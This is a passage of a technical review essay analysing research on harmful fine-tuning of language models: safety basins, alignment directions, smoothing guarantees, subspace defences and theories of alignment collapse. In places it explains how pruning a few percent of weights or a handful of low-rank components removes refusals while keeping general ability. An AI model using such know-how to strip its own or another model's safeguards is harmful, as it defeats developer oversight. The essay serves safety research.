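The distances in the harmful direction are close to the smallest the test could measure. The Llama-2 scan covered a range of 1.0 in 100 steps, so its distance of 0.0099 is about one step. The distances for Qwen-2 and Gemma-2 are smaller than a step, and must come from a finer scan or from interpolation. The edge of the basin is clearly much nearer in the harmful direction in all three models, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratios.

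The published formula for these distances has its inequality backwards. It takes the largest $|\alpha|$ at which $S$ is at or above a threshold, but a high $S$ means an unsafe model. Even when corrected, the formula takes the largest safe value on either side of the starting point, so a model that stayed safe up to $+0.6$ but failed at $-0.02$ would score 0.6.

The alignment direction may also be less special than its name suggests. In Peng and colleagues' sample answers, Llama-2 still refused a request for help with viruses at $+0.25$ along a random direction, nearly twice the distance that Yang and colleagues report for the alignment direction. That was one prompt, and the two teams may have defined "unsafe" differently. Still, Llama-2 seems to stay safe over long distances in random directions too, so the more striking result is how little it can move in the harmful direction before it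 becomes unsafe.

### Moving backwards along the alignment direction

The alignment direction can't be safe both ways. By definition,

$$\theta_{\text{aligned}} - d_{\text{aligned}} = \theta_{\text{base}},$$

so moving backwards by the full difference removes all the alignment training. Peng and colleagues tested this line in Llama-2. The ASR was high at the base model and low at the aligned one, with a flat safe region around the aligned model. The safe stretch therefore ends somewhere on the way back, and a definition that allows equal moves in both directions can hold only for moves shorter than that.

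A rough calculation suggests that this is a real problem for the reported distances. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B is a distance of 26 from the aligned version. If the aligned model's weights have a typical size of 0.02, their combined norm is about 1,670, which puts the base model at roughly $\alpha = -0.016$. Yang and colleagues report a distance of 0.6594 for Qwen-2, an earlier model of similar size. If the same distance applied in the negative direction, it would extend about 40 times as far as the base model.

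The figure of 0.6594 most likely describes the forward side, where each step exaggerates the alignment training. A model pushed that way may refuse more and more requests, including ordinary ones, yet a plot of attack success rate (ASR) alone would show it as perfectly safe. This matters for the AsFT training method because it penalises movement away from the alignment direction but not movement along it.

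Harmful fine-tuning, though, seems to make a model unsafe without moving it appreciably closer to its base version. If it simply undid the alignment training, the cosine between the harmful and alignment directions would be close to $-1$. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 10 to 500 examples from each of four harmful datasets, and the average cosine was 0.00063.

### Why being perpendicular doesn't make a step harmful

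Yang and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion from that small cosine. They write in the published abstract of *AsFT* that moves perpendicular to the alignment direction "rapidly compromise model safety". Random directions are a counterexample, because they are also almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, yet Peng and colleagues found a wide safety basin along them.

The finding that harmful updates are perpendicular to the alignment direction explains almost nothing about why they do harm, because harmless updates can be perpendicular to it too. In three dimensions, if the alignment direction is north, east and straight up are both perpendicular to it, even if east is harmful and up is harmless. In 7 billion dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction.

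Yang and colleagues compared their result with random directions and reported an average cosine of 0.0085. This is more than ten times the harmful figure, and they take the gap as a sign that the alignment direction contains information about safety. But 0.0085 is far too large for random directions in a model of this size. The formula that Peng and colleagues cite gives about 0.0000095, which is 890 times smaller. Even for a single 4096 by 4096 matrix, it gives 0.0002.

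The appendix table gives the average and spread of the random baseline but not how they were calculated. The formula gives the reported average, 0.0085, for vectors with about 8,800 entries. The rows and columns of Llama-2's main matrices have 4,096 or 11,008 entries, for which the formula gives 0.0125 and 0.0076. Yang and colleagues may therefore have averaged the absolute cosines of many rows or columns, but this is only a guess.

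Changing the baseline reverses the conclusion. At 0.00063, harmful updates look unusually unrelated to the alignment direction when compared with 0.0085. But if 0.00063 is a cosine over all the weights, it is about 66 times what chance would produce, so harmful updates would be unusually related to that direction. Either way, the angle is within 0.05 degrees of a right angle, so it can't explain the loss of safety.

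Another of their measurements is more informative. The effective rank of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, which are the strengths of its independent directions, divided by the largest one. A low effective rank means that a few directions dominate. Yang and colleagues found an average of about 179 for the harmful updates and about 700 for the alignment difference, and they compare both with a full rank of about 4,000. A fairer comparison is a 4096 by 4096 matrix of pure noise, whose effective rank is only about 1,740. Both results are still well below that, so training does concentrate its changes in a way that noise doesn't. (The harmful updates here must come from full fine-tuning, because a rank-8 LoRA update can't have an effective rank above 8.)

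The best way to test what makes a direction harmful is to change only the content of the training data. Chen and colleagues did this with two datasets from Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code made it give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. The datasets have the same programming prompts, but one has correct answers and the other has answers with hidden security flaws. Chen and colleagues computed a gradient direction from each dataset and moved Qwen2.5-7B along it. The safety basin was much narrower in the insecure direction, while the model retained its general knowledge about equally well in both. This links the narrower basin to the content of the data, without relying on the alignment direction.

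### A guarantee for every direction

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee that covers any fine-tuning, including the worst case. It uses randomised smoothing, a technique originally developed to protect image classifiers from tampered inputs. Instead of running a model with weights $\theta$, the developer adds fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight and runs the noisy version. Let $p$ be the average safety score of the noisy versions of the original model, from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning moves the weights by a total length $t$, the average safety score of the noisy versions is at least

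$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{t}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$.

The noisy versions of the model form two clouds of points, one around the original weights and one around the fine-tuned weights. If the centres are close together, the clouds overlap heavily, so the fraction of safe points must be similar in both. Suppose 90% of the first cloud is safe. In the worst case, all the unsafe points lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of fine-tuning. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, this boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the first centre. If fine-tuning moves the centre one standard deviation towards the boundary, the new centre is 0.28 standard deviations from it, and $\Phi(0.28) \approx 0.61$ of the second cloud is safe.

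For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use $\sigma = 0.003$ and $p = 0.9$, which gives these guarantees:

| Total change of weights | Guaranteed safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

The guaranteed region has a reported radius of 0.01, but at that distance the model is guaranteed to handle only 2% of harmful requests safely. That guaranteed share falls below half at a distance of about 0.0038.

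The theorem's guarantee covers none of the measured fine-tuning runs. The shortest, on AdvBench, moved the weights by 0.071, a distance at which the guaranteed score is practically zero. The runs on Alpaca went at least three times further. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, but argue that it can safely go further because it doesn't follow the worst direction. That may be true, but the evidence has to come from experiments, because the theorem doesn't apply outside the region.

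The guaranteed distance is only 0.0038, even though the noise has a total length of 251, because the noise has a spread of only 0.003 in any one direction and the guarantee must hold even if all the danger lies in that direction. No proof can improve this bound using the same information, because the boundary between safe and unsafe models could be flat, and in that case the bound is exact.

More noise would extend the guarantee to larger distances, provided the model stayed safe under it. Guaranteeing a score of 0.5 at the AdvBench distance would require $\sigma$ of about 0.055 with $p$ still at 0.9, but the same model's coding score had already fallen to zero at $\sigma = 0.006$. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues give the noise level behind their guarantee as 0.03 instead of 0.003, but even 0.03 would guarantee a score of only 0.14 after the AdvBench run.

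The theorem also covers only the noisy versions, so a company that deploys its fine-tuned model without adding noise, as is usual, gets no guarantee. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to jailbreaks, reasoning that changing a word in the prompt can have the same effect on the model's first layer as changing its weights. The permitted changes are tiny there too, such as swapping a word for the same word with a space in front.

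The researchers hope that as models grow, all fine-tuning might eventually fit inside the guaranteed region. Larger models have wider basins, and in theory very wide networks need to move less to learn a new task. The researchers accept that current models are not yet large enough. The basin of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 is nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-weight version, but the guaranteed radius is now about 18 times too small, and doubling $\sigma$ would only double it.

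### Widening the basin with noise during training

A developer could also try to widen the basin directly. At each training step, Chen and colleagues' GO optimiser adds random noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy position, and applies it to the original weights. The model thus learns to predict text well across a whole neighbourhood of settings:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\log p(x \mid \theta + \epsilon)\big].$$

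The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights on web text using GO with $\sigma = 0.01$, and trained a second model with AdamW, a standard optimiser. GO made the basin wider. In a shorter run of 40,000 steps, noise of 0.035 raised the AdamW model's loss from 3.05 to 7.41, but the GO model's only from 3.11 to 3.52.

The GO model also forgot less. When the models were fine-tuned on Alpaca after 300,000 steps of training, the GO model's loss on the original web text rose from 2.97 to 3.37, while the standard model's rose from 2.94 to 3.49. The GO model learned the new data at almost the same rate as the standard model. Results on the five multiple-choice and classification tests were mixed, with the standard model ahead on three after fine-tuning.

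Chen and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning should do no more damage than random noise, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model and noise changes it blindly. Their own results contradict this for moves of equal length. Noise of 0.005 raised the standard model's loss from 3.05 to 3.07, while fine-tuning on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, raised it to 3.51 after a move only a hundredth as long.

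Resistance to noise isn't a reliable guide to forgetting either. Chen and colleagues also trained models with continuous dropout, which adds noise to the model's internal signals, and with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against nearby weights chosen to raise the loss. Under the strongest noise, the better dropout model had a loss of 3.72, and the better sharpness-aware model had a loss of 5.01. After training on mathematics data had moved the weights equally far, the dropout model had the higher loss, at 7.47 compared with 5.88. The GO model did better than both, so its advantage may be real, but noise resistance can't fully explain it.

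The experiment didn't test safety. The models had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and the scores measured text prediction and general ability. A developer would add the noise during pre-training, before the model learns to refuse, and nobody knows whether a safety basin formed later would also be wider. Even if it were wider in random directions, the model might not be able to move any further in harmful directions before becoming unsafe. Testing this would require training a much larger model with the noise, aligning it, and then fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples.

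## Whether safety occupies a separate part of the weights

If only a few directions are dangerous, a developer might not need to limit how far fine-tuning moves the weights in other directions. This requires safety to occupy a part of the weights that other abilities don't need.

### Regions, subspaces and sets of weights

Researchers use the phrase "safety region" for at least three different things. A basin is a region around a point, and to keep a model inside it, the developer limits the length of the move in every direction. A subspace is a set of directions, together with everything that can be made by combining them. Here the developer removes the part of the update that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest alone, however large it is. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, an update $\Delta$ becomes

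$$\Delta - UU^{\top}\Delta.$$

A set of weights is simply a list of individual numbers in the model. The developer freezes those and trains the others.

Safety can depend on very few directions in weight space even when it depends on many weights. For example, suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, and refuses harmful requests as long as their sum is at least 1.9. A distance limit would have to forbid moving the weights more than about 0.07 in any direction. A subspace defence would hold the sum fixed and allow any change that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. Lowering either weight alone by more than 0.1 would end the refusals, so a freezing defence would have to freeze both, leaving nothing to train.

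### The weights that refusal needs

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that a model needs for refusing but not for much else. They used the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat and scored every weight with SNIP, a measure originally designed for deciding which weights to delete from a network:

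$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|.$$

One study scored each weight by estimating how much the loss would change if that weight were set to zero. It computed the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. It then selected the weights with the highest refusal scores, excluding those that also scored highly on the ordinary instructions.

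Setting the remaining weights, less than 3% of the total, to zero raised the 7B model's ASR to nearly 100%. Its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 originally. Without the striking-out step, accuracy fell to about 0.35. Three of the tests offer two options and three generally offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375, and that model had lost practically all its measured ability. Even a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 loses about two-fifths of the margin over guessing.

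Wei and colleagues separated safety from general ability more cleanly with directions than with individual weights. They split each weight matrix into components, found the ones that mattered most for refusals, and removed only the part perpendicular to those that mattered most for ordinary text. Removing six such components out of 4,096 raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 71% and left accuracy at 0.58.

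These tests show that refusal needs certain parts of the model, but a defender needs refusal to survive as long as those parts stay the same. To test whether it does, Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest refusal scores in Llama-2-7B-chat and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples.

| Share of weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
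| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

(These ASRs come from keyword matching, so they aren't comparable with the judge's 16.1% for Llama-2 after a full epoch on Alpaca.)

Freezing more than three times as many weights as the supposedly critical 3% did not preserve safety. Freezing two-thirds of the model helped after fine-tuning on ten examples, but hardly at all after a hundred. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. A simpler explanation may be that frozen weights still act on the output of earlier layers, so changing those layers can change the frozen weights' effect.

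### Keeping and removing the alignment directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* whether a subspace would isolate safety better than a set of weights. They used Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5 models at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. For each weight matrix, they split the alignment difference (aligned minus base weights) into perpendicular directions and ranked them by singular value. The top-ranked directions formed the candidate safety subspace.

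They then fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful exchanges, keeping only the part of each update that lay in the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, the harmful update should have kept much of its effect, while the mathematics update should have lost its effect. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is on GSM8K, and the harm score is a judge model's average rating on AdvBench, from 1 to 5.

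| Model | Accuracy, before → full update | Alignment directions only | Random directions only | Harm score, before → full update | Alignment directions only | Random directions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
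| Llama-2-7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions are powerful for learning of any kind and amplify useful and harmful updates alike. The results for the two smallest models fit that conclusion. In the other three models, the alignment directions carried clearly more of the harm than random directions did, but at most one point more of the mathematics accuracy, a difference within the noise of a test with about 1,300 questions. So the alignment directions may have some special connection with safety.

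Keeping the alignment directions reproduced only 32% to 46% of the rise in the harm score. These effects need not be additive, but much of the harm probably comes through directions that a projection defense would leave open. Measured by size, neither the harmful nor the mathematics update was concentrated in the top alignment directions, which supports the same conclusion.

A second experiment came closer to what a defender would do. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on the mathematics problems with 20% harmful data mixed in, then removed the alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Removing the alignment directions was, if anything, worse than removing random ones, because it lowered accuracy more and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. This result is based on the plots because the accompanying tables seem to show the opposite operation,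 with scores rising towards those of the fully fine-tuned model as the number of directions grows.

In the aligned models, the leading directions of the harmful update overlapped most with those of the mathematics update, not with those of the alignment update it was undoing. But the harmful and mathematics updates started from the same model and used the same training recipe, which could account for some of the similarity.

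To isolate safety from the rest of alignment, the researchers trained base models only on safe answers and repeated the tests. The safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one. But the safety training did not work well. Llama-2-7B's harm score fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own aligned version scored 1.74. The directions learned from this training are therefore a poor guide to where successful training stores safety.

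Further checks support the main result. No single layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B separated safety from mathematics, and a Llama model aligned with a different training method showed the same pattern. Two Qwen models kept their general knowledge and still rarely refused harmless questions, so the projections hadn't simply broken them.

### Harmful and harmless prompts inside the model

Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety is separate in a model's activations, the lists of numbers each layer computes while processing a prompt. They gave models 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful collections, then compared the main directions in which the activations varied. The directions for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped more than chance would predict. In some models, the directions for one harmful collection overlapped more with those for the mathematics prompts than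 with those for the other harmful collection.

A model can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones when their activations lie in the same subspace. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, harmful prompts sit at $(1, y)$, harmless ones sit at $(-1, y)$, and $y$ varies widely in both groups. Both groups span the same plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, but the sign of the first coordinate separates them perfectly. Something similar happens in real models. Wei and colleagues distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy using the output of a single attention head, and more than half the heads in Llama-2-7B-chat were good enough for this. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) also reports a linear separation in the same model.

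Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction in the activations can control refusal in a given model. They deny that such a direction is specific to safety or that it must survive fine-tuning. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes their claim much narrower than their paper's title.

### From a few sensitive directions to protection without cost

Projection defences such as Safe LoRA, which takes its safety subspace from the alignment direction, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe, need more than the finding that safety is sensitive to a few directions. To conclude that a developer can protect those directions without cost, we need five premises:

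1. Safety depends on only a few directions or weights.
2. The developer can identify them, whichever harmful requests are used for the search.
3. Fine-tuning harms safety only by changing them.
4. They stay the same throughout training.
5. Useful learning doesn't need them.

The claim that safety depends on few directions or weights has the best support, and recent work has strengthened it. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) ranked weights by the gradient of a safety score with respect to each weight, multiplied by the typical spread of similar weights. Adding noise to the top 1% raised the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B from 15.3% to 59.1%, while noise on a random 1% left it at 15.6%. In the 70-billion-weight version, the rate rose from 16.2% to 56.3%. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that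 the gradients from different refusal examples lie in so few directions that one example nearly covers them.

The way developers train for safety may affect how concentrated it is in the weights. After the training in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), deleting "safety neurons" reduced ordinary accuracy more than it had before. *NeuronGuard* (2026) and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) treat concentration as a weakness and train models to spread safety over more neurons. *Addition by Subtraction* does this by deleting the most important neurons during training so that new ones take over.

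Identifying exactly which weights safety depends on is harder than finding some that affect it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, ran four published search methods on ten sets of harmful requests. They couldn't reproduce one method's results. For each of the other three, they divided the number of components found in all ten searches by the number found in at least one. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat, this ratio was 0.29 to 0.42, depending on the cut-off, and 0.17 to 0.24 after they excluded weights important for ordinary tasks.

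Those scores understate how much the searches agree. If ten searches each found 100 weights, with 80 common to all ten and 20 unique to each, the score would be 80/280, or 0.29. Still, the choice of requests clearly mattered. With two of the methods, requests about similar kinds of harm led to more similar weights, so a developer who searched with requests about cybercrime might leave refusals about drugs less protected. Li and colleagues present this as a problem with the methods' consistency and don't claim that the methods never work.

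Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment is the most direct evidence against the premise that fine-tuning harms safety only through the sensitive weights. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) gives a weaker hint that the premise is wrong. Its method starts LoRA training in the weight directions that matter least for safety and also constrains the model's internal response to harmful prompts. The harmful score was 3.6% with that constraint and 52.0% without it. However, training can leave the directions it starts in, so this result doesn't prove that changes in those directions damaged safety.

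Qi, Wu and colleagues give the best reply to the freezing result. They fine-tuned three aligned models of 7 to 14 billion weights on news classification, medical questions and school mathematics, updating only the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose by at most 1.1 points, whereas training a random 10% of weights raised it by 8.8 to 11.4 points. On a second, harder set, the rate rose by up to 2 points with their method, so the paper's summary is slightly too favourable in putting the loss within 1%.

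The random comparison shows that it matters which weights are frozen, not just how many. But the defence freezes 90% of the model, which is much more than a small critical part. Every method in the comparison trained only 10% of the weights, so we can't tell how much freezing the rest reduces task performance. The three tasks are also milder than the general instruction data on which Wei and colleagues' version failed.

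Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, accept that there are few sensitive directions. But they argue that training which starts out perpendicular to these directions can curve back towards them, so a projection fixed at the start may fail even if the directions were identified perfectly.

Ponkshe and colleagues dispute the remaining premise, that useful learning doesn't need the protected directions. However, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples hurt refusals far more than two other recently learned abilities. If safety and usefulness were fully entangled, fine-tuning should damage them about equally. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) suggests that safety may look mixed with other concepts only because researchers examine the raw activations. It proposes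 using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of more specific features. In the paper's idealised mathematical model, this recovers the safety directions almost exactly, while a direct search always leaves some error.

The strongest experimental reply comes from Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), who claim in *LSSF* to have found a small safety subspace that is stable during fine-tuning and separate from general ability. They fine-tuned an aligned model on harmful data, reversed the resulting weight change, and kept only the part in directions that the aligned model used for refusing. Adding this part to a Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on news classification raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 4% to 100%, while its accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.85. An earlier method that added the whole reversed change raised the refusal rate to only 51% and cut accuracy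 to 0.69.

This is good evidence that a developer can restore refusals through a small subspace with little loss of performance on a narrow task, but it doesn't show that blocking the same subspace during fine-tuning would have preserved them. Other successes with localisation have the same limit, because training a small set of weights can add refusals to a model even if fine-tuning the other weights can remove them. *NeST* (2026) restores safety by training only the safety neurons it has located, and Qi, Wu and colleagues cut the HarmBench ASR of the base version of Llama-3-8B from 41.2% to 7.4% by training 1% of its weights on safe answers.

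## Why training on harmless data can still lead out of the basin

Fine-tuning on general instruction data with no harmful content raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests from under 1% to more than a third. This is surprising if refusal depends on only a few directions in parameter space. Random noise almost always misses such directions, and updates from fine-tuning on an unrelated task, such as recipes or film reviews, should miss them for the same reason.

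### The odds of an accidental hit

Suppose refusal depends on $d$ perpendicular directions out of $n$, and let $P$ be the projection that keeps only the part of an update lying in those directions. If the update $g$ has length 1 and points in a random direction, then on average

$$\|Pg\|^2 = \frac{d}{n}.$$

With 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, this is one part in 7 million. Chen and colleagues' longer run on Alpaca moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights a distance of 3.14. If that move had been random, its component in the sensitive directions would have been about 0.0012 long, a sixtieth of the whole distance that harmful fine-tuning covered.

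In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, published in February 2026, Springer and colleagues start from this estimate and argue that it must be wrong about real training. Harmless data do break safety, the failure can be abrupt, and it varies from task to task in ways that the similarity of the data doesn't predict. (They also cite Wei and colleagues' pruning experiments, but the harmless deletion of a random 3% of the weights is just what the estimate predicts.)

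These observations show that fine-tuning updates aren't random, but they don't explain why. The simplest explanation is that, from the first step, the gradient of the new task points partly along the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call this the first-order regime and consider it the easy case. They focus instead on tasks whose gradient starts out almost perpendicular to all the sensitive directions, and argue that training can still curve towards them.

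### Three conditions for a curved path

Their argument uses three quantities, all measured at the aligned weights $\theta^*$. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for safe answers, $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, and $H$ is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, which gives the change in the gradient when the weights move. The Alignment Instability Condition holds when:

1. Safety is sensitive in only a few directions. The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$, which measure the sensitivity along its main directions, are all at least $\lambda$, and the remaining ones add up to almost nothing.
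2. Training starts out nearly perpendicular to those directions, so that $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
3. The task's curvature bends the path towards them, so that $\|F^{1/2}PHg\| \ge \gamma$.

The product $Hg$ in the third condition describes how the gradient changes as training follows it. $P$ keeps the part of that change in the sensitive directions, and $F^{1/2}$ gives more weight to the directions where safety is more sensitive.

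To see what follows, treat training as continuous motion, with time $t$ equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The weights move with velocity $-g$. As they move, the gradient changes at the rate $-Hg$, so the acceleration is $+Hg$. The usual formula for motion from a starting point then gives

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg + \text{terms in } t^3.$$

In the sensitive directions, the first term is negligible by the second condition. What remains is the acceleration term, whose length, weighted by sensitivity, is at least $\gamma t^2/2$. The safety loss is roughly half the square of that weighted length:

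$$\text{safety loss} \approx \frac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

The drift therefore grows with the square of training time, and the loss of safety grows with the fourth power, so doubling the length of a run would multiply that loss by sixteen. Springer and colleagues use this to explain why safety can seem stable for a while and then fail quickly.

### An example with two weights

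Take a model with weights $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0, whose losses are

$$L_{\text{task}} = -x + 0.5\,xy, \qquad L_{\text{safety}} = 50\,y^2.$$

Safety depends only on $y$. At the start, the gradient of the task loss is $(-1, 0)$, so the first update moves the model along $x$ alone. Checking that update would reveal no threat to safety.

But once $x$ is positive, the term $0.5xy$ means that lowering $y$ also reduces the task loss. Changing $y$ did not help with the task at first, and it began to help because training had already increased $x$. Here $Hg = (0, -0.5)$, so to leading order $x = t$ and $y = -0.25t^2$.

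| Time | $x$ | $y$ | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.08 |

The time doubles between the last two rows and the safety loss rises sixteenfold. The approximation stays close for a while in this example. At $t = 2$ it gives $y = -1$, and the exact value is −1.09. For a real model, the theorem guarantees only that the law holds for some initial stretch of training. Springer and colleagues don't estimate how long that stretch is, so nobody knows whether it covers a whole fine-tuning run or a few steps.

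Real training also differs from this smooth descent because most developers use optimisers such as AdamW, which divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step, a weight with a gradient of 0.001 moves about as far as one with a gradient of 1. So even if the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, the update can move the weights significantly along them, and the damage can begin immediately, even without curvature.

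### When the fourth power doesn't apply

The law assumes that the aligned model is already optimal for safety, with output probabilities that exactly match an ideal set of safe answers. There the safety loss has no slope, so a small drift raises the loss only in proportion to the square of the drift. If the model isn't quite optimal, the loss has a slope, and a small drift raises it roughly in proportion to the drift itself.

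For instance, put the safest value of $y$ at 0.01 instead of 0, so that the safety loss is $50(y-0.01)^2$. Training on the same task now raises the loss by 0.015 at time 0.2 and by 0.12 at time 0.4, which is an eightfold increase. Over shorter times the ratio falls towards four. The early growth of the damage depends on both assumptions:

| | Aligned model optimal for safety | Slope along the sensitive directions |
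|---|---|---|
| First update perpendicular to those directions | $t^4$ | $t^2$ |
| First update partly along them | $t^2$ | $t$ |

With a slope, drift in the right direction can also improve safety. Springer and colleagues weaken their assumption in an appendix, but they still require that no small change could improve safety in proportion to its size. This rules out any slope, so the theory still covers neither entry in the right-hand column.

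Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reach a different result by tracking the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer. For a single word, with probability $\pi^+$ of an acceptable outcome and $\pi^- = 1 - \pi^+$ of an unacceptable one, their formula for the change in that probability reduces to

$$\Delta S \approx \pi^+\pi^-\,(\tilde\pi^+ - \tilde\pi^-)\cdot\Delta z.$$

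Here $\Delta z$ is the change in the model's raw scores for each possible word, and $\tilde\pi^+$ and $\tilde\pi^-$ are the word probabilities within acceptable and unacceptable answers. The change in safety is proportional to the update, not to its square. The factor in front is 0.0099 for a model that is safe 99% of the time and 0.09 for one that is safe 90% of the time. It reaches zero only at perfect safety, which a language model can't reach because it never gives any word a probability of exactly zero.

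The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The probability of any event can differ between two sets of outputs by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. If the safety losses in the two-weight example were KL divergences, a loss of 0.005 would allow the share of harmful answers to rise by up to 5 percentage points, and a loss of 0.08 by up to 20. When the loss rises sixteenfold, the limit rises fourfold. So the share of harmful answers could grow with the square of time even if the fourth-power law for the loss were exactly right.

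Huang and colleagues also offer a more direct explanation of why harmless data do damage. In their equations, one force on the model depends on whether the training answers look more like its acceptable answers to harmful requests or its unacceptable ones. A harmless answer that starts "Sure, here is a recipe" has the same opening as a compliant answer to a harmful request, so it would push the model towards compliance from the first step. A second force, which they call rebound, pulls a strongly aligned model back towards less aligned behaviour, and pulls harder when the model's answers are less varied. The derivation assumes that the influence of one training example on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

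Real training may not start out perpendicular. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) compared the movement of a model's internal activations with a "reversion direction", which points back towards the behaviour learned in an earlier and larger phase of training. The two already overlapped substantially after a single update on harmless data, with a cosine of 0.43, which rose to 0.65 by step 20. The reversion direction is in activation space rather than weight space, so this result doesn't disprove the second condition, but it suggests that the first-order regime is more than a side case. Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety directions overlap with generally useful ones also suggests this.

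Even a small initial overlap can make the law fail. Adding $-0.1y$ to the task loss in the example tilts the first update slightly towards positive $y$. To leading order, $y$ is then $0.1t - 0.25t^2$. It rises, then falls, crossing zero at $t = 0.4$, where the safety loss is zero instead of 0.08.

### Two gaps in the mathematics

Springer and colleagues' corollary states that the safety loss is at least $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, up to a constant, whereas the derivation above gives $\gamma^2t^4/8$. The extra $\lambda$ doesn't follow, because $\gamma$ already includes the sensitivity through the $F^{1/2}$ in the third condition. The proof in the appendix also ends with $\gamma^2t^4$ alone. In the two-weight example, $\lambda$ is 100 and $\gamma$ is 5, so $\gamma^2t^4/8$ gives the correct loss of 0.005 at time 0.2, while multiplying by $\lambda$ gives 0.5. The error also distorts comparisons between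 models. If safety were a hundred times more sensitive in one model than in another, the same drift would cause a hundred times the safety loss, but the printed formula gives ten thousand times.

The other gap is more serious. The proof allows for an error that grows with $t^3$, and for short times $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$. At $t = 0.1$ they are 0.001 and 0.0001. An error of that size could cancel the whole effect, and in some cases it does. Keep the same task and change the safety loss to

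$$L_{\text{safety}} = 50\,(y + 0.25x^2)^2.$$

The safe weights now form a curved valley, $y = -0.25x^2$, instead of a straight one. The Fisher matrix at the starting point is the same as before, and all three conditions hold with the same values. Training follows the valley almost exactly, so at time 0.4 the safety loss is about 0.000008, one ten-thousandth of what the law predicts.

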